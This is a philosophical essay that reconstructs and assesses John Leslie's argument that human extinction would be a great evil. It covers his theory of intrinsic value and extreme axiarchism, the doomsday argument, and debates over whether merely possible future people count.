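# John Leslie on the ethics of human extinction and the value of future lives

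## Leslie's argument that human extinction would be a great evil

John Leslie (born 1940) is a philosopher who argued, in a book and several papers published between 1983 and 2010, that human extinction would be a great evil. His main reason was the loss of all the good lives that might have followed, rather than the deaths of the last people. He was arguing against philosophers who think that people who never come to exist do not count, and against those who think an empty world would be better than ours because nobody suffers in it.

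Before he wrote about extinction, Leslie worked on the question of why there is any world at all. In Lougheed's *An interview with John Leslie* (2025), he recalls going up to Oxford already half convinced that a good world exists because there is an ethical need for it. Oxford philosophers around 1960 regarded such ideas as nonsense. After taking his degree and writing advertising copy for a couple of years, Leslie went back to write a thesis on the idea, which he finished while teaching at the University of Guelph in Ontario. He defended it at length in *Value and Existence* (1979) under the name extreme axiarchism. He then turned to cosmology because he was interested in why the universe suits life. There the physicist Frank Tipler told him about the "doomsday argument", the cosmologist Brandon Carter's probabilistic argument about how long humanity is likely to last. Leslie's first reaction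 was "What nonsense!", but he became the argument's best-known defender.

Leslie made his case about value first. In *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* (1983), he asked whether Earth would be "sadly underpopulated" if everything on it had died, and answered yes. The title of his five-page paper *The need to generate happy people* (1989) applies his favourite word, "need", to people who do not exist yet. In his book *The End of the World* (1996), he added a long survey of the dangers facing humanity and a defence of the doomsday argument, with a chapter between them called "Why Prolong Human History?" In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he allowed for a weakened doomsday argument and still gave humans a good chance of lasting five centuries. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), he concluded that our chances of colonising the galaxy cannot be high, but that we should still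 work to make them as high as possible.

Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, lists Leslie's 1996 book among the works that assume extinction would be bad and go straight to how to prevent it. This seems unfair, since Leslie had been arguing for that claim since 1983 and gave it a chapter of the book.

### Two ways for extinction to be bad

A war or plague that killed everybody would hurt and kill billions of people, and almost everyone agrees that this would be dreadful. People disagree about whether it would also be bad that nobody came afterwards. The philosopher Émile Torres sorts the positions according to how people judge that absence. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out, so a painless and voluntary end would not be bad at all. On a further-loss view, the lasting absence of people is an evil in addition to the harm of dying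 out. Pro-extinctionists think the absence would be an improvement, although most of them condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

Leslie held a further-loss view, and the opponents he identified in 1983 fit Torres's other two categories fairly well. One group said that life's absence could not be sad, since nobody would be there to be sad about it. The other preferred the absence because living can be nasty.

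Leslie's list of disasters is the clearest sign that he thought extinction itself would be bad, however it came about. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced the book's list in his review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), and "unwillingness to rear children" comes first among the man-made disasters that people often overlook. Nobody need suffer or die early in that scenario, so someone who cared only about how humanity ended would have no reason to list it with nuclear war. According to John Reilly's review in *The Long View* (1998), Leslie pointed out that the human race would be extinct by 2400 if it had Germany's birthrate. That date looks too early, because at about 1.3 children per woman each generation is a little over 60 per cent the size of the one before, which would still leave some millions of people in 2400, but the population would keep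 shrinking.

### The argument in five steps

Reconstructed from what Leslie wrote and said over the years, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some lives have intrinsic value.
2. The absence of such lives can be a misfortune even if nobody is left to regret it.
3. The possible lives of future people count, even though those people may never exist.
4. Those lives would on balance be good, and there could be very many of them.
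5. So extinction would be a very great loss.

For Leslie, a thing has intrinsic value if its existing entirely alone would be better than there being nothing. His example, in the interview with Lougheed, is the pleasure of a dinosaur basking in the sun. Nobody had a duty to produce that pleasure, yet it was good that it existed. Leslie says there is an "ethical requirement" for such things, meaning a need for a good thing to exist whether or not anyone could or should bring it about. Moral duties, which fall on agents, correspond to only some of these needs.

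Lives have this value, whatever species leads them. In *The end is nigh*, a newspaper article announcing the book, Leslie (1996) discussed the suggestion, which he attributed to several people working on artificial intelligence, that it might be good if computers replaced all of us, since they could be smarter, happier and longer-lived. Without claiming that humans are special, he replied that it is far from clear that a computer would ever be conscious, and therefore far from clear that it would have a life worth living.

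Many philosophers deny that anything has intrinsic value in Leslie's sense. The prescriptivists, who were prominent in the Oxford of his youth, thought that to call something good is to issue an instruction rather than report a fact. David Hume thought that ethical talk expresses our feelings. J. L. Mackie, whom Leslie regards as Hume's greatest modern defender, thought that when things strike us as objectively required, we are feeling social pressure that we have internalised. Leslie does not claim to have refuted any of them, and he grants that intrinsic value "could be as fictitious as dragons". Denying intrinsic value need not change much in practice, since a follower of Hume can loathe the thought of extinction and spend a lifetime trying to prevent it. But a Humean can't say that someone who is indifferent to extinction is mistaken about a fact, and Leslie wanted to be able to say that.

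Step 2, which the first group of opponents attacked in 1983, follows almost immediately from step 1 on Leslie's definition of intrinsic value. If a good life has intrinsic value, then that life existing alone would be better than nothing at all, so nothing at all would be worse. But if nothing existed, nobody would regret it or be worse off because of it. Hence one situation can be worse than another without being worse for anybody in it. Anyone who rejects step 2 must therefore reject intrinsic value as Leslie defines it, most likely by insisting that "better" always means "better for someone". That position is respectable, but it is a much stronger claim than the observation that nobody would be left to regret extinction.

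In *The end is nigh* Leslie complained that many philosophers see ethics as merely a device for keeping the peace among whoever happens to exist, and teach that merely possible people cannot have a right to be born. In his notes to the 1983 paper, he charged Trudy Govier and Jan Narveson with "moral indifference towards happy people who are merely possible". Leslie could reply that none of the five steps mentions a right, and that the dinosaur had no right to its afternoon in the sun. The argument needs a good life to be a good thing to have in the world, and this to remain true even if the person who would have lived it is never born.

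Leslie also criticized John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would agree to under fair conditions. In those notes, Leslie wrote that Rawls had noticed that a contract theorist has no grounds for doubling the population if happiness is spread among people in the same proportions as before. The average view, which ranks populations by well-being per person, gives no grounds either. Leslie thought this was a fatal defect in the average view, and that Rawls had passed over it because Rawls's own theory shared it. If twice as many equally happy people would be no better, it is hard to see why half or a quarter as many would be worse, and a theory that gives no reason against shrinking the population gives little reason against its reaching zero. Reilly reports that Leslie made the same complaint in the 1996 book, where he objected that Rawls's principles do not imply that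 a large population is better than a small one, or even better than none.

Step 4 claims that future lives would be good on balance and that the good in them could make up for the bad. Pessimists such as Arthur Schopenhauer deny the first claim. Negative utilitarians, who draw on an idea of Karl Popper's and give reducing suffering priority over producing happiness, deny the second. Both views are less eccentric than they may sound. Knutsson (2016), in *How Could an Empty World Be Better than a Populated One?*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Mendola's judgement that "our real world is in fact worse than nothing". He also quotes Leslie's observation that philosophers who debate whether a benevolent God made the world regularly point out that all its misery might give it negative value. Philosophers who sincerely make this point should find extinction less alarming than most people do.

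In his 2010 paper, Leslie suggested that if humans spread across the galaxy, perhaps only one in a hundred thousand of all the humans who would ever be born would have lived as early as we do. About 50 billion people have been born so far, so the total would be around five thousand trillion. Leslie had a loss of that scale in mind, or at least thought it possible.

The step from "very many good lives" to "a very great loss" also assumes that value adds up from life to life. This is roughly the total view, on which a population is better the greater its sum of well-being. It implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In *Doom soon?*, a review otherwise sympathetic to the book's main thrust, Torbjörn Tännsjö (1997) complained that Leslie had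 neglected this problem. The complaint seems right as far as it goes, although one can think that five thousand trillion good lives are worth a great deal without thinking that numbers can make up for any drop in quality.

### Philosophy as a danger to the species

Leslie thought this dispute had practical consequences. The threats he lists in *The End of the World* include nuclear, biological and chemical war, the destruction of the ozone layer, greenhouse warming, disease, asteroids, nanotechnology and experiments in high-energy physics. Under the heading "Risks from philosophy", he also lists threats associated with religions, Schopenhauer's pessimism, negative utilitarianism and the prisoner's dilemma (in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated).

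An ethical doctrine could contribute to human extinction. As Reilly explains in his account of the book, survival may at some point require a deliberate sacrifice, such as holding back from a nuclear second strike or restructuring an economy now to limit warming much later. A leader who believed that extinction would be no loss would have one less reason to make that sacrifice. Leslie thought that the leading ethical theories of his day did not supply that reason, and he wrote, in a line Knutsson quotes, that scores of his fellow professionals saw "no moral call" to keep humanity going.

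Leslie acknowledged the weak point in *The end is nigh*, joking that such doctrines would threaten our survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". There is little evidence that people do. His best example came from computing, where at least one expert had announced that he was working towards replacing humanity, apparently because of a view about what would be good. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright objected more to Leslie's tone than to his causal claim. In a passage that Knutsson translates, von Wright did not find it "scandalous" that some philosophers cannot say yes when asked whether humanity's survival is good.

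Leslie put the chance that humans would avoid extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell objected that this was merely what Leslie felt inclined to say. Leslie had described the risks in detail over two chapters but declined to combine them, on the ground that the total cannot exceed 100 per cent, and Bracewell said any actuary could have shown him how. Bracewell is right about the method. If one multiplies the chances of surviving each danger, the total risk never exceeds 100 per cent. For example, ten independent dangers of 3.5 per cent each leave almost exactly a 70 per cent chance of survival. But nobody has measured the chance of a nanotechnology disaster, so Leslie would have had to multiply guesses, and the result would still have been a guess.

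Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction also relied on the doomsday argument. Suppose an urn holds either 10 balls or 100, numbered from 1, and you draw number 3. That draw is ten times more likely if the urn holds 10, so you should become more confident that it does. Leslie treats your place in human history as a draw of this kind. If humanity ends soon, roughly one in ten of all the humans who ever live will have been alive with you, because of the population explosion. If it lasts for many more centuries or fills the galaxy, the figure might be one in 10,000. Finding yourself here and now is less surprising if the end is near, so you should raise whatever risk of early extinction you had estimated from bombs and germs. Greenberg objected in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books, that nobody drew us at random from all humans past and future, so the urn is no guide.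 Tännsjö was also unconvinced, but Antony Flew, quoted in Smith's *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (1998), found the argument "manifestly valid". The argument concerns only how probable extinction is, not whether it would be bad.

Leslie applied the doomsday argument cautiously. He told Smith that he put the risk at 5 per cent before considering the argument and 30 per cent after; in *The end is nigh* the second figure is 40. Applied in full, his own numbers would raise the 5 per cent risk to about 98 per cent, because one in ten is a thousand times one in 10,000 and the odds would be multiplied by a thousand. He explained to Smith that he held back because the universe may well be indeterministic. If the length of human history is not yet settled, there is no fixed total of humans among whom we could be surprisingly early.

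That restraint also matters to the argument about value. At full strength, the doomsday argument halves the odds of a long future against a short one whenever the number of people in the long future doubles, which offsets the larger number of lives at stake. If we start with a 5 per cent risk of a short history of 100 billion people in all, the long future can never add more than about two trillion lives to the expected total, however many the galaxy could hold. If we did throw away a colonised galaxy, the loss would be as great as before, but someone weighing the stakes in advance could no longer count on thousands of trillions of lives.

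## The theory of value in "Value and Existence"

When Leslie argued in 1983 that a dead Earth would be sad, he had spent more than a decade defending the bolder claim that it would be sad if nothing existed at all. He thought this might explain why there is a world. *Value and Existence* (1979) contains the full defence, and his *Efforts to Explain all Existence* (1978) gives the core of it in four pages.

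Leslie called the theory extreme axiarchism. Axiarchism is the view that value rules the world, largely or entirely, and anyone who believes that a good and all-powerful God made everything else is an axiarchist. Leslie's version is extreme because it holds that things exist without a maker, as a direct result of the ethical requirement that they should. If there is a God, God exists for that reason too. Leslie told Lougheed that he now prefers the name Platonic creation because readers kept overlooking the difference between axiarchism and his extreme version. Plato suggested in the *Republic* that the Good gives existence to all known things without itself being an existing thing.

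### How a need might create a world

Leslie thinks that even if there were no matter, no minds and no God, it would still be true that a good universe was possible and a round square impossible. He thinks there would also be a need for a good universe to exist, which he calls "ethical" for lack of a better adjective. Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher with a similar theory, prefers "axiological", which means having to do with value.

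A need of this kind can't be a moral duty, because duties fall on agents and here there are none. Nobody had a duty to provide the dinosaur's pleasure in the sun. Leslie's other example is God, who cannot have had a duty to create himself, even if his existence was very much needed. Even an agent who could meet such a need may have only a weak duty to do so. Leslie (2019), in *Infinity and the Problem of Evil*, allows that a duty to create minds that would enjoy existing might be much weaker than the duty not to destroy them, which bears on whether anyone must have children.

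Leslie suggests that the need for a good universe might itself bring the universe into existence, an idea most philosophers balk at. He grants that ethical requirements are not creative by definition, just as bachelors are not poets by definition. But some ethical requirements might still be creative, just as some bachelors are poets.

The usual explanations for why anything exists fail, which is a reason to consider value, even if it seems an odd place to look. No existing thing can explain why anything exists, since it is part of what needs explaining. Nor can logic, because on Leslie's view logical necessities only determine what a thing must be like if it exists. That leaves facts that would hold even if nothing existed, most of which seem unhelpful. Roberts (2014), in *Axiarchism and Selectors*, a defence of the theory, gives the example that three cats and four more cats make seven.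 This is necessarily true but leaves open whether there are any cats. According to Roberts, it is also necessarily true that the best world ought to exist, and this truth is at least about existence.

Leslie offers no mechanism by which a need could create anything, and he doesn't think one is missing. He compares the matter to whether two after-images match in colour, which depends only on what each of them is like. In the same way, a supremely strong ethical requirement either is enough to account for a thing's existence or is not. Taliaferro, reviewing Leslie's 2007 book *Immortality Defended*, agrees that some powers must be basic but finds it more plausible that they belong to individual things than to abstract principles. We know from our own case what it is to bring something about because it is good, but nothing helps us grasp how a principle could do so. Taliaferro's view seems stronger,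 because the after-images already exist when we compare them and so are a poor model for how something comes to exist.

Another objection is that many needs obviously go unmet. Leslie answers that an ethical requirement takes effect unless a stronger one overrules it. He borrows this from theologians, who explain murders and earthquakes in the same way. He says it is not clear that a complex world of life and freedom could make crimes and natural disasters impossible, or that a dreamlike existence would be better. Derek Parfit, writing in the London Review of Books (1998), thought that the world's apparently pointless evils still gave us reason to reject the theory. Steinhart, in *Axiarchic Polytheism*, condenses the theory into a formula that amounts to saying that whatever ought to be so is so. This can be believable only if "ought" means what ought to be the case after all the conflicts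 between requirements are settled.

### From an empty universe to a dead Earth

Leslie asks his readers to imagine that scientists had found a way to annihilate everything, and to consider whether the resulting blankness would be "in no way unfortunate". Anyone who thinks it would be unfortunate has accepted that a situation can be bad with nobody in it to find it bad. The absence of people is then not enough to show that a dead Earth could not be sad. This supports step 2 of the extinction argument, that the absence of good lives can be a misfortune even if nobody is left to regret it. Whether a dead Earth would be a misfortune depends on how good the missing lives would have been.

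Annihilating everything would also kill everybody, so a reader who recoils from the example may be recoiling from the killing. Leslie avoids this problem in another version, in which there had never been any persons. He thinks it would still have been a good thing for a universe containing persons to come into existence. This version matters for step 2, but it will probably strike people less forcefully. Someone who holds that "better" always means "better for someone" will reject both versions. Leslie's examples show how much that person has to deny, but he has no proof that would compel them to change their mind.

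Puccetti (1993), in *Does the Universe exist because it ought to?*, raised a different objection, that the question of why there is something rather than nothing is flawed because we can discover that there is something but nobody could ever discover that there was nothing. If sound, this might also seem to count against step 2, since nobody could discover a universe without life. But Leslie had already answered the objection in 1978. Nobody could truthfully say "There are no things", because those words would be four things. This shows only that some situations are possible even though nobody could verify them. A dead Earth could be verified, since we have discovered that the Moon is lifeless and astronomers elsewhere could discover the same about Earth.

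### Mackie's objection and Leslie's answer

J. L. Mackie gave *Value and Existence* a chapter in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), his case against belief in God. He called Leslie's theory "a formidable rival" to belief in a benevolent creator, and thought that people who insist on an ultimate explanation might do better with it than with God. He found no contradiction in the idea that a need could bring something into existence without any mind being aware of it. He also agreed that when ordinary people call a thing good, they imply that it ought to exist whatever anybody wants. But he thought they were wrong. Leslie's theory requires objective values, and Mackie had argued in 1977 that there are none, so he preferred a naturalistic view. Leslie replied at length in *Mackie on Neoplatonism's 'Replacement for God'* (1986).

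In *A Spinozistic Vision of God*, Leslie (1993) explains what makes such values objective. Enjoying a chess problem is really better in itself than being burned alive, just as Africa is really bigger than Iceland.

In the interview with Lougheed, Leslie concedes that his own ethical beliefs come mainly from social pressure, as Mackie's account would predict. That origin doesn't make them false, since most of us also learned from other people that China is larger than Spain. Leslie is also untroubled that nobody can see ethical requirements, because eyes and electron microscopes can detect what things are like but not whether things like that ought to exist.

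Mackie had complained that the link between a thing's goodness and its ordinary properties is mysterious. Leslie answers with a point of Mackie's own, that it would be absurd for a thing to be good in one situation and not in another that is virtually identical. If enjoying Mozart's *Exsultate Jubilate* on Monday is intrinsically good, enjoying it on Friday must be good too. If intrinsic goodness is a fiction, it is necessarily absent on both days. Either way, there is a necessity involved. Leslie (2000), in *Our place in the cosmos*, had already pointed out that it cannot be a logical necessity, because Mackie admitted that objective values are logically possible. Mackie therefore has to rely on a necessity that goes beyond logic, just as Leslie does.

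This leaves the dispute undecided. Leslie shows that goodness would not be linked to things in some uniquely mysterious way, but he gives no reason to think that goodness exists, and a follower of Mackie can say that we should not believe in invisible properties we can do without. Leslie doesn't claim otherwise, and says he "knows" that some things are better than others, but less firmly than he knows that two and two make four.

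### What the extinction argument needs

The extinction argument depends on some lives being good whether or not anyone approves of them, but not on their goodness having the power to create anything. Leslie treats these as separate questions, allowing that intrinsic value might be a fiction and that, even if it is real, its creative power might be a myth. Parfit believed in intrinsic value but not in its creative power. In a passage that Roberts quotes, Parfit says it is inconceivable that undeserved suffering could have failed to be bad in itself, but that it seems clear "that value does not rule". Someone with those views could accept every step of the extinction argument.

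A follower of Hume can deplore extinction too, but only on the basis of someone's feelings. If people had always been indifferent to whether humanity continued, and the last generation died out contentedly, a follower of Hume could deplore this only from outside the scenario, by appealing to feelings that nobody in it had.

The creative part of the theory is therefore optional, and Leslie might have been better off without it when he wrote about extinction.

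### Why prevent extinction if value rules the world?

If whatever ought to exist does exist, there seems to be nothing left for anyone to do. If humanity's long future ought to exist, it will come about without our help, and if it ought not to, we would be wrong to work for it. Leslie was aware of this kind of problem by 1971, when he published "Morality in a World Guaranteed Best Possible", a paper he cited in the first note of *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?*.

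One way out comes from Leslie's remark to Lougheed that the need for humans to make decisions freely may overrule other requirements, even when those decisions lead to war. Consider a mother who wants her son's homework done well but also wants him to do it himself. She has a good reason not to step in, but he still has every reason to do the homework. Similarly, if the need for free decisions overrules the need for humanity to survive, nothing guarantees that we will survive, but our survival would still be good. That gives people a reason to act, and some of them can.

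If free decisions make extinction possible, this solution requires a free world in which people might destroy themselves to be better than a safe world without freedom. Freedom would have to be very valuable to justify risking something like five thousand trillion lives, especially since extinction would also end free decisions. The solution also works better for nuclear war than for asteroids, because nobody decides to send an asteroid, although people can decide whether to build something that would deflect it. For asteroids, Leslie has to rely on his suggestion that no complex world of life and freedom could rule out natural disasters.

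Nagasawa (2021), in *Personal Theism vs. A-personal Axiarchism*, argues that axiarchists can't answer the problem of evil as well as theists can, and that if they adopt the theists' answers, their view becomes theism. Leslie's appeal to freedom looks like such borrowing. But even if Nagasawa is right, his objection makes little difference to the ethics of extinction, because a theist who thinks that God leaves people free to destroy themselves has the same reason as Leslie to try to stop them.

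Extreme axiarchism doesn't give anyone grounds to relax either. Leslie can always suppose that some stronger requirement lies behind a disaster, so even human extinction next year would be compatible with his theory. This is a serious weakness in a theory meant to explain the world, but it also means that believers can't treat it as a promise that we will survive. Leslie didn't treat it as one, and in 2010 he was still urging people to make humanity's chances as high as possible.

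### Infinite minds and finite losses

The theory also makes reality so good that losing humanity might seem not to matter. In a passage from *Value and Existence* that Steinhart quotes, Leslie writes that axiarchism "demands the existence of as much good as possible". He took this to its limit in *Infinite Minds* (2001), where reality consists of infinitely many minds, each eternally contemplating everything worth contemplating. On this view, our universe is a pattern in the thought of one of these minds. Leslie thought it plausible that nothing could be better than such thinking, and that the value of the minds adds up, so more of them are always better.

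Steinhart finds a mathematical flaw in this. Any set of facts that a mind might know is smaller than some other set, so no mind can be unsurpassable. He proposes instead an endless hierarchy of ever greater minds. On both views, reality contains infinitely much good.

Suppose that each of the infinitely many minds is worth at least one unit and that the rest of human history would be worth five thousand trillion. If we add up the minds one by one, the running total eventually passes any number, and it still does if we subtract five thousand trillion. So the total is infinite with or without humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the general problem in *Infinite Ethics*. We can only do a finite amount of good or harm, and in the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding or subtracting a finite amount changes nothing. If we judged actions by their effect on the total, feeding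 a starving child and preventing extinction would both be pointless.

But we can compare two worlds without comparing their totals. Take a world in which humanity soon dies out, and another with exactly the same contents plus five thousand trillion more good lives. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the values of the things in the smaller world, with a zero for each missing life, and let *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on be the values of the corresponding things in the larger one. Both lists have infinite sums, but we can add up the differences:

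(*b*₁ − *a*₁) + (*b*₂ − *a*₂) + … = five thousand trillion, at one unit per life.

Everything in the smaller world is also in the larger one and is just as good there, so if good lives add value at all, we can rank the larger world higher. This method requires us to keep track of which mind is which, because if every second mind in an endless row vanished, we could still pair the remaining minds one-to-one with the original ones. We can keep track in the case of extinction, provided the rest of reality carries on as before.

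Leslie answers the question in his 2019 paper, although he was writing about God rather than extinction. He asks whether it would be idiotic to think that Mozart increased the worth of a cosmos that already contained an infinitely good God, and whether it would then have been all right to make Mozart miserable. He also asks whether adding ninety-nine minds in infinite agony would make things no worse if there was already one. He concludes that even infinite value may not be the greatest possible value, because a situation with more good things in it can surpass it. If Mozart could add value to such a cosmos, so could the rest of humanity.

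We don't usually measure losses as a fraction of everything. By that measure this loss would still be vanishingly small, but five thousand trillion lives would still be five thousand trillion times as many as one. Leslie's belief in immortality doesn't make the loss smaller either, because immortality would be some comfort to the last people but would do nothing for people who never lived. According to Taliaferro, he defends three kinds: the dead still exist at earlier points in time, they may go on to share more and more of the divine mind's thoughts, and the mind that lived their lives continues for ever.

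The 2019 paper does not discuss a harder version of the problem. If a long and happy human history is worth contemplating, presumably the infinite minds already contemplate it. On Leslie's view, a universe exists by being a pattern in such a mind, so a history very like the one we might lose would exist anyway, perhaps infinitely many times over. Leslie could reply that one more happy history is still worth having. He says that a mind's existence is no less worth having because there are others like it, and that a sunset does not become boring when several people watch it. But if there is already as much good as possible, it is hard to see how our survival could add any. Free decisions might help again, if part of what exists depends on what we choose. Otherwise, Leslie's best course is to rest the case against extinction on intrinsic value, without the infinite minds. He regards them as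 speculation in any case, and if they don't exist, there may be no other copy of the future we would lose.

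## Do people who might never exist count?

If humanity dies out soon, the future people whose lives Leslie valued will never exist, and many philosophers think this is a good reason not to count them. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson supplied the usual slogan for this view: we have a duty to make people happy, not to make happy people.

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) defended utilitarianism against the objection that it obliges us to have as many happy children as possible. He replied that we have a utilitarian duty only when we can say whose happiness would go up or down. He imagined a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise because a city of very happy Martians is joining the country. The average does go up, but none of the existing Fervians is any happier. Narveson thought that having a happy child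 is like annexing the Martians. The child is not happier than before, because it did not exist before, and apart from side effects nobody else is happier either.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart asked whether a humane person would be indifferent between a universe of one million happy beings and one of two million, all equally happy. Smart preferred the larger one. Narveson answered that this was a matter of taste. We have a duty to keep our promises, but nobody thinks we must make as many promises as possible so that we have more to keep.

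Leslie thought Trudy Govier's *What Should We Do About Future People?* (1979) took the same position. In his notes to *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?*, he specified that the happy people at issue were "merely possible (rather than likely to exist)".

### Possible people and future people

That distinction matters, since hardly anyone thinks we may bury poison that will leak in 2150 just because its victims have not been born yet. Narveson and Govier were setting aside people whose existence depends on what we decide. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, shows that this line is hard to draw. If you decide to have a child and succeed, the child was a possible person relative to your decision, but it was also going to exist. Some people are therefore both possible and future people, so we can't say that future people count and possible people don't.

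McMahan considers repairing the principle by ignoring, in any given choice, everyone whose existence depends on that choice. This is at least consistent, but it ignores far too many people. Who is born depends on which sperm meets which egg, and McMahan would not exist if his mother had gone to a different university. A choice between two environmental policies changes whom people meet and when they conceive, so the two policies eventually lead to almost entirely different populations. Nearly everyone in either population is then a merely possible person relative to the choice, and under the repaired principle we should ignore how well they would live.

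The same example is a problem for the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Suppose one policy leads to a billion people with decent lives, and the other to a billion different people with much better ones. If we choose the first policy, nobody is worse off than they would have been, because the people it produces would otherwise not have existed. Most of us still think it is the worse policy. Derek Parfit (2017) calls narrow principles of this kind "deeply mistaken" and argues that they also imply we would do nothing wrong if we all chose to have no children and so ended human history.

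This establishes only part of what Leslie needs, because the two policies lead to populations of the same size. Someone could hold that whoever lives should live as well as possible and still see no loss if nobody lives at all.

### Wronging nobody and losing nothing

Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would bring a woman called Eve into existence for sixty years of happiness, with no suffering and no burden on anyone else. If you don't press it, Eve will never exist, so she can't complain. Leslie could agree with all of this, since his argument doesn't rely on a right to be born. Even if you treated nobody wrongly by not pressing the button, the missing sixty years of happiness still matter to how good the world is.

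This also helps explain why Leslie cites Robert Adams in the notes to his 1983 paper. Adams argued that God would not wrong anyone by failing to create the best possible world, since its inhabitants would never exist to be wronged. Leslie also cites Richard Swinburne, who agreed with Adams and thought a creator blameless so long as the lives created were worth more than nothing. This is Narveson's reasoning applied to God, and it implies that God would also have been blameless for creating nothing. But few believers would say that creating nothing would have been just as good, because that would mean God had no reason to create anything. So a believer who accepts Adams's view of blame still needs a separate view about value, and Leslie was offering one.

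Some philosophers think Leslie's side can give a better reply, one that uses the person-affecting view's own terms. Parfit proposed that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have, and he counted being given a good life as a benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, use this principle to argue that by not creating happy people we fail to do what would have been good for them, and so can wrong them. Leslie has less to defend if he doesn't claim that people who are never created can be wronged.

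There can be a need for happy people without any particular couple having a duty to produce them, just as a hospital can need blood without any particular passer-by having a duty to give it. As donors stopped giving, those who remained would have a stronger reason to give, and if everybody stopped, something would have gone badly wrong. Leslie can say the same about his scenario in which people become unwilling to rear children. Each couple may be within its rights, and the result may still be a disaster. Palazzi (2014) discusses this kind of extinction in *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* and rejects Leslie's main claims.

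McMahan has since put the difficulty as a dilemma, and Melinda Roberts (2025) quotes it in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (This is not the Roberts who defended axiarchism.) If our reason to create a happy person is weak, then our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If it is strong enough to explain why extinction matters so much, then people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. I think Leslie can escape the dilemma because extinction would prevent so many lives. Even weak reasons to create each person could together give us a strong reason to avoid extinction, so long as such reasons add up.

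A couple who decide against a third child give up one life, or one family line, and their other plans can easily outweigh the weak reason to have the child. Extinction might prevent five thousand trillion lives, and that many weak reasons could together be overwhelming.

Narveson later moved somewhat towards Leslie's view. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he says that the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing and a reason to have children, although it doesn't benefit the children and nobody has a duty to have them. But he says such lives should matter to us because benevolent people like there to be happy people and because extra people are useful to their neighbours. A last generation content to do without both would therefore be making a mistake on Leslie's account but not on Narveson's.

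### The average view and Rawls

Leslie complains that, on the average view, adding people at the same level of welfare is no gain. For example, one billion people at a welfare of 10 have an average of 10 and a total of 10 billion, while two billion people at 10 have the same average and a total of 20 billion. Narveson had the opposite objection to averages, that the happy Martians raise Fervia's average without doing any Fervian any good.

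The view has other odd results. If the second billion people had a welfare of 9, they would lower the average to 9.5, so adding them would count as a change for the worse even though they were all glad to be alive. In a world where everyone is at −10, adding a billion people at −9 would count as an improvement. An empty world has no average, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. A defender could average over everyone who ever lives, but then extinction would be bad only if future people would be better off than people have been so far.

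In Rawls's theory, the people choosing principles do not know who they will turn out to be. A selfish chooser can expect a welfare of 10 in either of the two worlds above, and so has no reason to prefer the larger. Rawls himself criticized the average view because of the risk of ending up far below the average. If the choosers also didn't know whether they would exist, they would have reason to prefer a larger population. But this change gives merely possible people a say, and a contract theorist who allows it has conceded most of what Leslie wanted.

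### The asymmetry

Narveson thought that a child's future happiness is no reason to have it, but that its future misery is a reason not to. McMahan named this pair of claims the asymmetry. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström applied something like it to the whole species, in a passage that Knutsson translates. Bergström thought it made no great difference whether 10 or 100 completely happy generations came after us, but a substantial difference whether 10 or 100 unhappy ones did.

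Most people find both halves of the asymmetry plausible. But the obvious reasons for ignoring the happy child apply to the miserable child too, since both are merely possible. McMahan argues that existence can't be *worse* for the miserable child than never existing, because if the child had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was better. He thinks existence can still be *bad* for the child. If so, a happy existence can presumably be good for a child in the same way.

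Narveson's explanation was that we break a duty not to inflict misery only if we have made somebody miserable, whereas if we create nobody, there is nobody we have failed to make happy. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, similarly says that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will really be miserable. But if we create a happy person, an actual person will really be happy. Narveson shows that someone whose only duties are to existing people can't break one by staying childless, but he doesn't show that only such duties matter.

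Roberts has a better reply, because she agrees that merely possible people matter and that a happy existence benefits them. But she counts a person's loss against a world only if that person exists in it. The miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the world where it suffers, while the happy child's loss counts against nothing, because the child misses out only in a world where it never exists. In support, she says you could not make up for mistreating a kitten you are holding by bringing twenty happy kittens into existence. That seems right, but it may show only that creating a happy life counts for much less than sparing an existing one, as Leslie himself thought. Roberts objects that people who say this never say how much less. But this objection seems weak, since nobody can say exactly how much less a headache matters than a broken leg either.

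A case of McMahan's poses a more serious problem for her view. Suppose we could settle a distant planet with a great many happy people and a much smaller number of miserable ones. If only the misery counts, it seems we must leave the planet empty. Roberts replies that settling it is permissible, because each possible settler has a very good chance of a good life. But she accepts that the world with the settlers is worse than the world where the planet stays empty. Any real human future will contain some miserable people, so by the same ranking it would seem to be worse than a painless extinction, even though Roberts would permit us to carry on.

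Treating the addition of happy people as neutral also creates a logical problem, which the philosopher John Broome pointed out. Suppose that adding Ann at a welfare of 5 would leave the world exactly as good as before, and that adding her at 8 would too. Then the world with Ann at 5 would be exactly as good as the world with Ann at 8, which is plainly false. Roberts avoids this by counting an addition as neutral only if no available alternative would be better for the person added. Oddly, the ranking of two worlds then depends on whether a third was available.

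### Frick's alternative

Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, answers Broome differently. He thinks that a larger population is often neither better nor worse than a smaller one, nor exactly as good. Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because adding people, though supposedly neutral, can cancel out a real harm. On this view, a change that slightly harms existing people and also adds many happy people may be neither better nor worse overall, and Frick accepts this consequence.

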